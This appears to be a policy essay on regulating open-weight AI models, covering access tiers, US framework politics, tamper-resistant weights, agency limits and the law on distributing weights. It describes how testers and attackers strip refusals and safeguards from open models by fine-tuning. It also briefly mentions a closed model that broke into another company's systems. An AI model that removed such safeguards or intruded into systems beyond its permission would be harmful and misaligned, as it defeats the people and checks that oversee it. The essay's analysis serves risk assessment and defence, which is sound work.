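A developer can also wait to publish a model's weights until it has launched a better model. Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of a Grok 2 model in August 2025, a month after it launched Grok 4. A rule that required this delay would guarantee defenders a period in which they had a better model than the public did. A company could make that period very short by launching a slightly improved model, so the rule would have to specify how much better the successor must be. Even then, a model that can help somebody make a pathogen would be just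 as dangerous after its successor appeared.

Under a compute cap, a rule that keeps general models closed until they are superseded would keep the last models closed for good, because nothing would supersede them once training stopped at the cap. A rule that delayed release by a fixed period of one year would let them become public after that year. A tool-only regime meant to keep the best general models off the internet should prefer the first rule, even though the second sounds stricter.

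### The Centre for Future Generations' tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel combine several of these methods into one scheme in *Beyond the Binary*, a paper written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank.

The first step is to assess what a model can do in specific threat scenarios, such as an attack on a power grid. Government AI safety institutes would write the tests and set the thresholds. Specialists in chemical weapons, biology and infrastructure would advise them, as a scientific advisory board advises the international body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Security agencies could contribute classified information. The evidence might be presented as a safety case, as the UK's AISI has suggested.

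The result determines the level of access. The three writers expect most models to fall below the thresholds, and these could stay open to anyone. If a model exceeds a threshold but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it, as they can now apply for genetic data from UK Biobank. A wider group could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights. If no form of release is safe, nobody outside gets access. The writers accept that this could eventually leave most of the world without the most capable models.

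Under the scheme, safety institutes set the standards, developers apply them and governments enforce them, but no body has the final say when a developer and a safety institute disagree. The scheme also gives no numbers for its thresholds. The proposal favors formal international standards but describes the process of setting them as too slow for AI.

Their best argument for common standards is an inconsistency from 2025. Anthropic placed extra protections on Claude Opus 4 because it might help people make biological or chemical weapons. A few weeks later, DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index. But regulators would still need the danger tests, because a general index doesn't measure how much a model helps with weapons. R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4 despite its higher score.

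### The positions of July 2026

The dispute became urgent after the launch of Kimi K3, when reports suggested that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Mozilla, Hugging Face, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has more than 250 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

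The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model on release and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent teams will find more flaws in a model than its developer would. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose "premature restrictions".

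Many of the signatories would benefit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that people run open models on, and cloud companies rent those chips out. That doesn't make the arguments wrong, and the one about defenders has some support, since Hugging Face used an open model against an intrusion. The demand for demonstrated harm is harder to justify, because nobody can recall an open model after the harm has been demonstrated.

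Rules that keep narrow models open would give the letter's signatories part of what they want. They imagine organisations using efficient, specialised models for most work and the largest models only for the hardest problems. But most specialised language models start from a general one, as the many thousands of versions of Qwen do. If developers stopped publishing general models, companies would have to build specialised ones from ageing versions of those models, from scratch or on somebody else's server.

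Anthropic replied within days with a statement in which Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open weights. His main worry is that an authoritarian state will build stronger AI than America's, a danger that doesn't depend on whether the state publishes its models. His second worry is misuse and poor alignment, which he thinks open weights may make worse. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use such models wouldn't help, because legitimate businesses aren't the ones likely to misuse them.

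He proposes mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might agree to some of them because biological weapons threaten it too. He rejects the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders, and would use the tests to settle both questions.

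The statement doesn't specify what happens to a model that fails. If the developer may still publish it, the test is only a warning, but otherwise the policy bans some open-weight models case by case. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, accepts such bans and argues that reviews would be ineffective without them. Anthropic and the signatories therefore do disagree, although both oppose banning open-weight models as a category.

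### The American exemption

Eleven days after the letter, the Trump administration showed AI companies a framework for reviewing models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing several people briefed at the White House, reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't restrict models developers have already released. Two people familiar with the discussions gave Reuters a similar account, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*.

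The White House did not publish the framework, so no official text confirms the exemption. The Federal Register did publish the order behind it, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June. The order tells agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share such a model with other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using that section of the order to create a licensing requirement. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, so officials must have added the exemption later, when they wrote the framework.

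The exemption has a practical defence, because the framework relies on companies that want good relations with Washington. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI, and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

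But that defence doesn't cover American developers. MacCarthy points out that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that had broken into another company's systems. Under the exemption, publishing the weights would spare the newer model a review that the older one could have had, even though published weights, unlike a closed model, can't be withdrawn.

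Testers should remove an open model's safeguards themselves and measure what it can do without them. Such a test is more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because it measures what the public will get. It also answers the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that objection by saying that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, by distillation or fine-tuning. His answer is weak, since the company running a closed model can watch for both.

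The administration soon began to reconsider. On 5 August, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told the industry they might include open models later. The following week, according to 凤凰网, an official told WIRED that he expected the framework to cover open models within months, once they matched Anthropic's Mythos models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials worried that customers would avoid open models if only closed ones could get the government's approval, which could discourage American companies from developing them. The same officials admitted that requiring up to 30 days of testing could also hold back AI development.

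According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished in September, so it is hard to tell whether officials have changed it. The voluntary accord that six companies signed with Trump that month promises audits and outside evaluations but leaves companies to police themselves. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

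### Where narrow ends and general begins

None of these policies sorts models by breadth. A tool-only regime might have reason to, because a narrow model lacks one of the three properties that define a forbidden system. The regulator would then have to say which models are narrow.

The developer's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether a model is narrow, since anybody can call a model a coding assistant. Training data is a better guide but still ambiguous. For example, Alibaba made its coding specialist, Qwen2.5-Coder, by further training a general model on about 70% code and 30% ordinary text and mathematics.

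The regulator could instead give each model a broad set of unrelated tasks and count how many kinds it can do. But a weak general model might fail nearly all of them and be classed as narrow, even though a little more training would improve it at everything. The count depends on where the regulator sets the pass mark, so it measures ability as well as breadth.

It helps to try actual cases. Suppose one regime publishes narrow models and closes general ones, while another goes only by measured danger.

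AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It can't read an instruction or operate a computer, and a scaffold could make it pursue a goal only by adding a second model to do the planning. Both regimes would probably leave it open. *Beyond the Binary* recounts that the US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2025 that biological design tools of this general kind could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own.

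Google DeepMind has nevertheless restricted such a model, AlphaFold 3. It described the model in May 2024 but at first offered it only through a website, and later gave the weights to academics who applied. By the end of that year, other groups had published comparable models under looser terms. A restricted tier for narrow models may therefore not stay effective for long when training is cheap and the method is public.

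Rules based on labels would treat a coding model of about 30 billion parameters as narrow and leave it open. A regulator who looked beyond the label would have to call it general and close it, because the programs it writes can do almost anything a computer can, including send emails, move money or control laboratory equipment. Such a model may also have started as a general one, as Zhao and colleagues' software-repairing agent did from a Qwen3 model of this size.

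A regime based on danger would test how well the model hacks after somebody has removed its refusals and trained it further. Today's models of this size are probably well below the level of Mythos, where the American official expected reviews to start, so they would stay open for now. The choice of rule matters most to ordinary users in this case, because these are the agents that fit on a home computer.

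A narrow model trained only on virus genomes could predict which changes would help a virus spread or escape immunity, but couldn't write a sentence. Rules based on how general a model is would let anyone download it, while rules based on how dangerous it is would restrict it to a few vetted laboratories or forbid its release.

There is some evidence for this danger. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo, a family of open models trained on DNA, to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of about 300 designs worked. These viruses are harmless to people, and experts had to select, build and test them. Evo 2's developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from its training data, which suggests they took the risk seriously.

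A narrow model such as a biological design tool may well be more dangerous than a weak general one, such as a chatbot that runs on a phone, but that depends on who has it. *Beyond the Binary* compares the National Academies' fairly calm report on design tools with a RAND study of general language models, which warned that the models were quickly approaching expert-level performance in biology. A skilled virologist would gain more from the design tool, but a novice couldn't use its output and would gain more from a general model that explains laboratory work and helps when an experiment fails.

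The two kinds of model can also work together. A general agent could run the design tool and interpret the results for somebody who doesn't understand them. Tests of each model alone would miss this, so testers would have to give a general model the specialised tools that are already public. Because the two can be combined, closing capable general models would make open narrow ones somewhat safer.

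| Model | Regime based on generality | Regime based on measured danger |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Open | Open, unless tests find substantial help with toxins or pathogens |
| Coding model, about 30 billion parameters | Closed, or open if the regulator trusts the label | Open until tests on modified versions show serious hacking ability |
| Narrow virology model | Open | Vetted laboratories only, or no release |
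| Weak general chatbot | Closed | Open |

The regimes differ on the last two models, and a regime mainly concerned with misuse should follow the right-hand column. It would have to choose its tests carefully, because the American order covers only hacking and would miss the virology model even without an exemption for open weights. Amodei's tests include biology, but exempting every startup and university could leave out the developers most likely to build such a model. A regulator could close this gap by requiring a test whenever the training data covers dangerous pathogens, however small the model is.

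The rule based on generality is crude, but it protects against abilities that testers did not think of or could not yet bring out. The table doesn't show this advantage. A danger test measures what people can get out of a model at the time of the test. Better training data and methods can bring out more later, so a general model that passes may still become dangerous. No training method will turn a narrow model like AlphaFold into a hacking tool.

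Drawing the line at generality also fits the aim of preventing autonomous agents better than testing for hacking and biology skills does, because an agent could be good at making money and persuading people but mediocre at hacking and biology. Regulators with that aim could test for autonomy directly, by training each model to act as an agent and measuring how long and varied a task it can finish without help. That seems better than drawing the line at generality, because it would close capable general models and leave the phone chatbot open.

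### Models that are already public

A strict rule based on generality would cover nearly every language model that people have already downloaded. Private copies would survive any removal order, and thousands of products that use these models would depend on forbidden software. Özcan and colleagues avoid this by not requiring developers to withdraw existing models, many of which they expect would count as low-risk. The American framework reportedly leaves all released models alone. A regime based on danger could test the most capable released models and remove only those that fail, which would at least make them harder to find.

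Banning a new model does little good if anybody can already download one that is at least as dangerous. A regulator might therefore allow any release that adds at most a small amount, ε, to the danger of the most dangerous public model. But each release can then raise the baseline for the next, and after n releases the permitted danger may have risen by as much as nε. With a new best open model every month or two, as in 2026, the baseline could rise by a seemingly minor amount six to twelve times a year.

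A fixed ceiling would stop this, although it would do little at first if public models had already passed it. The regulator would also have to consider how many people could run each model. A new model that hacked as well as Kimi K3 but ran on a gaming graphics card would not change the worst that public models can do, but it would give far more people that ability.

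## Whether weights can be made to resist conversion

Choosing between closing general models and accepting whatever people build from them would be easier if a developer could publish a general model that stayed a tool after strangers retrained it. Researchers have tried three ways to build limits into the weights: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the weights so that later fine-tuning fails, and storing risky abilities in modules that the developer deletes before release. Almost all of this work is meant to keep knowledge of a subject, such as virology, out of a model, or to keep the model refusing harmful requests. Preventing a model from acting is a different and probably harder problem.

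### Leaving material out of the training data

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge during initial training, and this knowledge is hard to remove afterward. The obvious remedy is to keep dangerous text out of the training data.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them without text related to biological threats. Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words such as "pathogen" and keeps those with few or none. A small language model then reads the rest and decides which to discard. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skips the second stage and discards every document the word search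 flags, which was 8% to 9% of the total.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. After up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the models still did poorly on questions about the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the initial training, had failed within several hundred steps. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

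The retraining took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost $70 to $140 at the rental prices used earlier, so the computing cost would stop nobody. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle is the data. The harmless stand-in data and tests they used cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to collect.

Filtering has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of biology text in several of the datasets for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document it is given. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered many of the biology questions correctly when given the relevant passage.

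### Training the weights against fine-tuning

A second approach starts with a finished model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. In each round, the researchers simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the current weights for 64 steps. They then adjust the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. If θ stands for the weights, the method minimises

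a × L_attack(θ after the simulated fine-tuning) + b × L_keep(θ)

The first loss is high when the attacker has recovered the withheld knowledge, and the second is high when the model has lost its ordinary abilities. The values of a and b set the balance between the two.

The team applied TAR to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Without any safeguard, the model answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%. After attacks that usually lasted 500 steps, the TAR version averaged 35.2%, while models with rival safeguards again scored above 60%. But TAR lowered scores on unrelated knowledge by an average of 10.6 points across three subjects, a loss few developers would accept voluntarily. Even among the attacks the team tried, TAR protected against some better than others.

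*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including one hardened with TAR, and none kept its refusals against every attack. The test concerned refusals, so it doesn't show that missing knowledge is equally easy to restore. The paper also notes that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed at most several hundred. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* is also the developers' own measurement, although they published the models so that others can check it.

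Casper and colleagues think developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, because enough of it will undo any safeguard. That would still help against an amateur, but much less against a group that can spend thousands of dollars, especially since one successful attacker can publish the result.

### Removable modules

A developer who filters the training data has to train two models to offer one version to vetted virologists and another to the public. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes GRAM, a method that produces both versions from one training run. Anthropic mentioned this work, which it did jointly with AE Studio, in its July statement on open weights.

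GRAM adds several small modules to each layer of the network, one for each risky subject. The researchers label the training text by subject. In their main experiment, virology text always changed the virology module but changed the shared weights only about half the time. The output of a layer is

h_out = m_1 E_1(h_in) + m_2 E_2(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E_1 is the shared part, which is always on, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights, and keep the full model on a server for approved users.

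The team trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they removed a module, the model became about as poor at predicting text on that subject as a model trained on data with that subject filtered out, and stayed nearly as good as an ordinary model at everything else. Getting the same five combinations of abilities by filtering would have taken five training runs.

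GRAM also worked better than filtering when labels were incomplete, which matters because nobody can label the whole internet correctly. With labels on only half the text, the GRAM model predicted text on removed subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. A model at 60% is still far from ignorant, but the figure overstates what it knows about the subject, because much of the ability to predict specialist text comes from general knowledge of language. Nobody can tell by how much without asking the model questions.

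| Method | Model size | Retraining | Loss of ordinary ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Withstood 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | None found outside biology |
| TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion | Withstood most attacks, usually of 500 steps | 10.6 points on average |
| GRAM, Roland and colleagues | 50 million to 5 billion | Tested on only about 0.5 million tokens | Small |

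The retraining test for GRAM was about 600 times smaller than the one for filtering, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the removed ability. They also don't know what happens when a developer then trains the model to follow instructions, as the developers of nearly all popular models do. This training could strengthen or blur the separation between modules.

### Measuring the worst case before release

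OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as the company could make it in biology and hacking. This kind of test estimates what the public could do with the weights while the developer can still withhold them, but it doesn't make the weights more resistant to conversion.

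The team assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals and retrained it with reinforcement learning, using web browsing for biology and 264 practice problems for hacking. The retrained model did no better than OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly every test. In small simulated networks, it completed no attacks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the "High" level of danger in either field, and OpenAI released the original model.

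This is much closer to what a tool-only regime needs than a test of the model as released. Aguirre's definition of a passive system requires it to stay passive under modest modification, and a regulator could use the same procedure to check whether a model does. OpenAI did not use it for that purpose. Its safety framework also tracks a third danger, AI that improves itself, which depends on general agentic skill, but the team left this out of the tests because gpt-oss was far from the "High" level and, in their view, more fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such abilities much.

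The hacking tests unintentionally measured agentic skill, since most of the failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, used tools incorrectly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Extra training barely helped, which didn't surprise the team because gpt-oss had already had extensive agentic training. But a year later, training on expert-written tasks from Mehta and colleagues clearly improved Kimi K2.7 Code, which was also already an agent. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a worst-case estimate can become outdated while the weights remain public, if somebody produces better training data.

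OpenAI gave considerable weight to how much gpt-oss added to what other open models could already do. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps changing and that the company judged it without external oversight. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that small additions can build up over a series of releases. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests.

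### Why withholding knowledge does not withhold agency

Filtering worked for biological threats because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it doesn't work for what they call propensities, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge. Experiments with filtering out toxic text have given disappointing results.

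Agency fits neither category well. It is a skill made up of planning, writing code, using tools and noticing when something has gone wrong, and ordinary text is full of examples of these. Repair manuals and troubleshooting threads, for instance, both contain examples of planning. A filter that removed all such text would leave very little to train on. The same skills also help a model answer questions, since a long answer needs a plan and a useful answer to a programmer usually contains code.

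Modules face the same difficulty. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones. Their experiment put Lisp in a module but left the common programming languages in the shared part of the model. Separating one rare language from the others is much easier than separating programming from everything else.

Hacking depends partly on specialist knowledge and partly on general skill. Moonshot reports that removing cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training lowered the model's score on a hard exploit benchmark by less than 10 points. A model that is very good at programming can apparently do most of the hacking without that data.

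A shortage of training data protects filtered biology models, but there is no such shortage for agentic training, because thousands of recordings of successful agents are free to download. If the 71,498 recordings that Zhao and colleagues used were as long as those of Pan and colleagues, they contained about 1.3 billion tokens, more than four times what the filtered models withstood. So even if weights were as resistant to agentic training as the *Deep Ignorance* models are to biology training, a group could exceed the tested limit with the kind of data that others already publish. A model that planned well enough could also act as an agent through a scaffold, which requires no fine-tuning because it doesn't change the weights.

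Turning a filtered model into an agent may also make the filtering less effective, because an agent can search for the documents that were filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find those documents too, so the model adds little. Their argument is convincing when the information is easy to find and understand, but less so when finding it takes days of reading or putting it together takes expertise.

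Filtering can therefore help a regime meant mainly to limit misuse, particularly in biology, where defences take years to prepare. It does almost nothing to stop a filtered model from acting on its own to run a business, write software or move money.

### Attempts to limit agency itself

No one seems to have published an experiment on making weights resist agentic fine-tuning, although one could exist under another name. Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that future safe releases would probably need to prevent users from tuning a model toward certain tasks, but they were thinking mainly of biology and hacking.

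TAR's formula shows why this would be hard. In biosecurity, the questions a model should fail and the ones it should answer come from different fields, so both losses can be fairly low at once. With agency, the first loss would be high if the model learned to plan and program well after fine-tuning, and the second would be high if it planned and programmed badly before fine-tuning. The researchers might find weights that keep both losses low, for example in a model that can write a single program but can't learn to carry out a long project. But the gap between those two abilities is small, and ordinary agentic training closes it.

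Developers could instead try to block all fine-tuning. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) mentions "fragile" weights that broadly lose their abilities when fine-tuned. But it calls preventing unauthorised steering of highly capable open-weight models an unsolved engineering problem. Fragile weights would also be useless to hospitals and small companies that want to adapt a model, and they would still work in a scaffold.

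Training a model to decline to act is easier, but the behavior is unlikely to last. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that ordinary agentic training, with no harmful examples, made models better at their tasks but less likely to refuse harmful ones. A model trained to decline to act might lose that behavior in the same way, without anyone trying to remove it.

Boddy and Joseph (2025) make the closest proposal to a limit on agency itself in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*. They divide agency into how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking people, and how long it persists with a goal despite obstacles. They hope to measure each from the model's internal state as it runs and adjust it with "sliders". To control persistence, for example, the software would replace h, the internal state at some layer, with h + αv, where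 v is the direction in which persistence increases and α is chosen to keep persistence at the permitted level. Regulators could then set a ceiling for each industry, or one for all systems.

Boddy and Joseph have not tested the idea, and lowering persistence may also make a model worse at answering difficult questions. The slider is software that runs alongside the model, so even if it works, a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. A law could require a company to use it on its own servers, where an inspector could check the setting.

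## Whether a ban on distributing weights could be enforced

Nobody yet knows how to publish a capable general model that stays a tool after other people retrain it. A regime meant to prevent the public from obtaining such models therefore has to ban their distribution. Distribution covers several acts, and a ban that works against one may have no effect on the others.

### Four acts a law might forbid

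Publishing a large model's weights for the first time is the easiest form of distribution to police, because few organisations can afford to train such a model and nearly all of them release models under their own names. The announcement would show who released the weights, so the regulator would only have to prove that the model belongs to the forbidden class. An employee who leaks the files anonymously is harder to catch, although a careful company logs who opened them.

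Hosting means storing the files where others can download them, or running the model for customers. Hosts are usually companies with offices and bank accounts, so a court can reach them. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that the host knew what the file was. Hosts could compare each upload with a list of digital fingerprints of forbidden files, but this catches only exact copies. Changing one number, or rounding the weights to 4 bits, changes the fingerprint. An examiner who has both the upload and the forbidden original has a better chance of recognizing an altered copy, because fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their original values.

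Downloading is harder to detect. People who share files through BitTorrent do reveal their internet addresses, because it makes each downloader pass pieces on to others. The American record industry used such addresses to sue or threaten some 30,000 people between 2003 and 2008, but file sharing continued. Somebody who copies a model from a friend's disk doesn't reveal an address.

To punish possession, the state would have to find the weights on a machine it has legal grounds to search, and prove that the owner knew they were there. On an encrypted disk, the weights look like random data. Many owners would have downloaded their copies legally, so the law would need a deadline for deleting them, and inspectors couldn't check whether most people had complied.

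### Whether weights are speech

In the United States, a ban on publishing weights would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. The argument comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when the State Department used export rules to stop Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, from publishing an encryption program and a paper about it. Bernstein won in a district court and again before a panel of three appeals judges. The panel held that the First Amendment protected his source code, the form in which people write programs, because cryptographers use such code to express ideas to each other. The appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never reheard it, so the ruling is not binding precedent.

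In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned encryption, another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But it held that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary.

The case of Defense Distributed is closer to open weights, because people can use the files to do something dangerous in the physical world. In 2013 this Texas group posted designs for a 3D-printable pistol. The State Department told it to take them down because posting them might be an unlicensed arms export. The group sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to let it publish the designs while the case went on. The judges thought the risk to national security outweighed the temporary harm to the group. They didn't decide whether the files were speech, so the case is weaker support for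 a ban than it first appears.

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) argues that weights generally aren't protected as speech. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't learn what a model does by reading its billions of numbers. Weights mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Rozenshtein borrows a reply to the *Junger* decision from another law professor, Orin Kerr. Kerr argued that handing somebody a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but if that made the padlock speech, nearly every object and act would be speech about itself.

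Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. If someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the moderate test would apply. Users may also have a right to run models, just as the government could not ban a video game merely because nobody can read its compiled code. He answers that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. This answer supports a regime that closes weights but leaves hosted models available more than one that also forbids the hosted versions.

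Critics made two main free-speech arguments against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. One relied on the encryption cases, and the other held that the Constitution protects what models write. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls such criticism "quite weak". That seems right for a rule aimed at what a model can do, such as break into a network. A ban would be much easier to challenge if lawmakers defended it by pointing to a model's political opinions.

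A licensing scheme has the additional problem that it stops people before they publish, and American courts presume that such prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any scheme to license them include First Amendment protections. This is a sensible precaution, since nobody can predict how the Supreme Court would rule.

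When officials license speech, courts generally expect clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and they put the burden of proof on the government. These protections would make a tool-only regime harder to run. A rule against models that are "too easy to make autonomous" is probably too vague, but one that named a test, a passing score and a budget for the testers' own fine-tuning would have a better chance of being upheld. A classified test, like the one in Trump's June order, would be difficult for a developer to dispute in open court.

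The burden of proof may be the hardest requirement for the government to meet. The best evidence that a passive model is dangerous is an experiment in which testers turn it into a dangerous agent. If the testers fail but expect better training data to make this possible next year, the government would be asking a judge to forbid a release based on a forecast.

### Why export control stops at publication

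The United States already requires licences to send some technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to AI model weights. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for some recipients in allied countries. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule excluded open-weight models of any size.

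Export law generally doesn't cover software that anyone can get and pass on freely. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Beijing, but could have posted them publicly without one. The rule also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, so every strong open release would have weakened it further. An article in Just Security defends the exemption for open models on the grounds that controls on them would probably be porous and could disrupt innovation and reduce American influence.

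In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A letter to a single company took its place for AI models in 2026. On 12 June the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order led Anthropic to take both models offline. The Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company without a general rule. According to Lawfare, it was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of to chips. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration lifted the controls around the end of June.

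It is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its server answers a foreigner's question. A download is more clearly an export, since the file itself crosses the border, but the rules don't cover published weights. The department might be able to send a similar letter to an American developer that was about to publish. The developer would argue that the upload itself takes the weights outside the rules.

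Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious candidate. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The rule can slow the training of new open models, but it has no effect on copies of models already released.

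The exclusion for published software isn't absolute, however. When the Commerce Department took over the rules on most gun designs in 2020, it kept a licence requirement for files that are ready to feed into a 3D printer, even if somebody posts them publicly online. The department could try to make the same kind of exception for the weights of capable general models. If the exception survived a free-speech challenge, it would bind American developers, but it wouldn't stop Americans from downloading a Chinese model, because that is an import. Putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, which Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, expected in July, wouldn't stop those downloads either, because the list mainly restricts what people may send to a company.

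### Bills before Congress

The most developed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It covers general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning by the developer. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and hire outside auditors. The bill does not ban open weights, but it lists their release among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment.

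It also gives the commerce secretary an emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, puts the civil penalty for violating an emergency order at up to $10 million per violation per day, and the criminal penalty for wilful violations at up to ten years in prison. These penalties could stop a company from publishing a model, but would not affect copies that people already had.

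The threshold would probably miss the best open models of 2026. At six operations per active weight per token, Moonshot would have had to train Kimi K3 on about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, compared with the 15.5 trillion it used for Kimi K2. The bill lets the official in charge raise the threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, then within months developers will be able to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today while staying below the threshold.

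Most duties would apply only to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years. The independent assessments would apply only to companies with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue. A person who turned a downloaded model into an unsupervised agent at home would have no duties under the bill.

One clause in the bill would help prevent a gradual rise in accepted danger. It excludes from catastrophic risk any information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore could not excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that an earlier open model gives them too. The clause on weapons is looser. It covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", so a developer could argue that an earlier open model has already made such assistance public.

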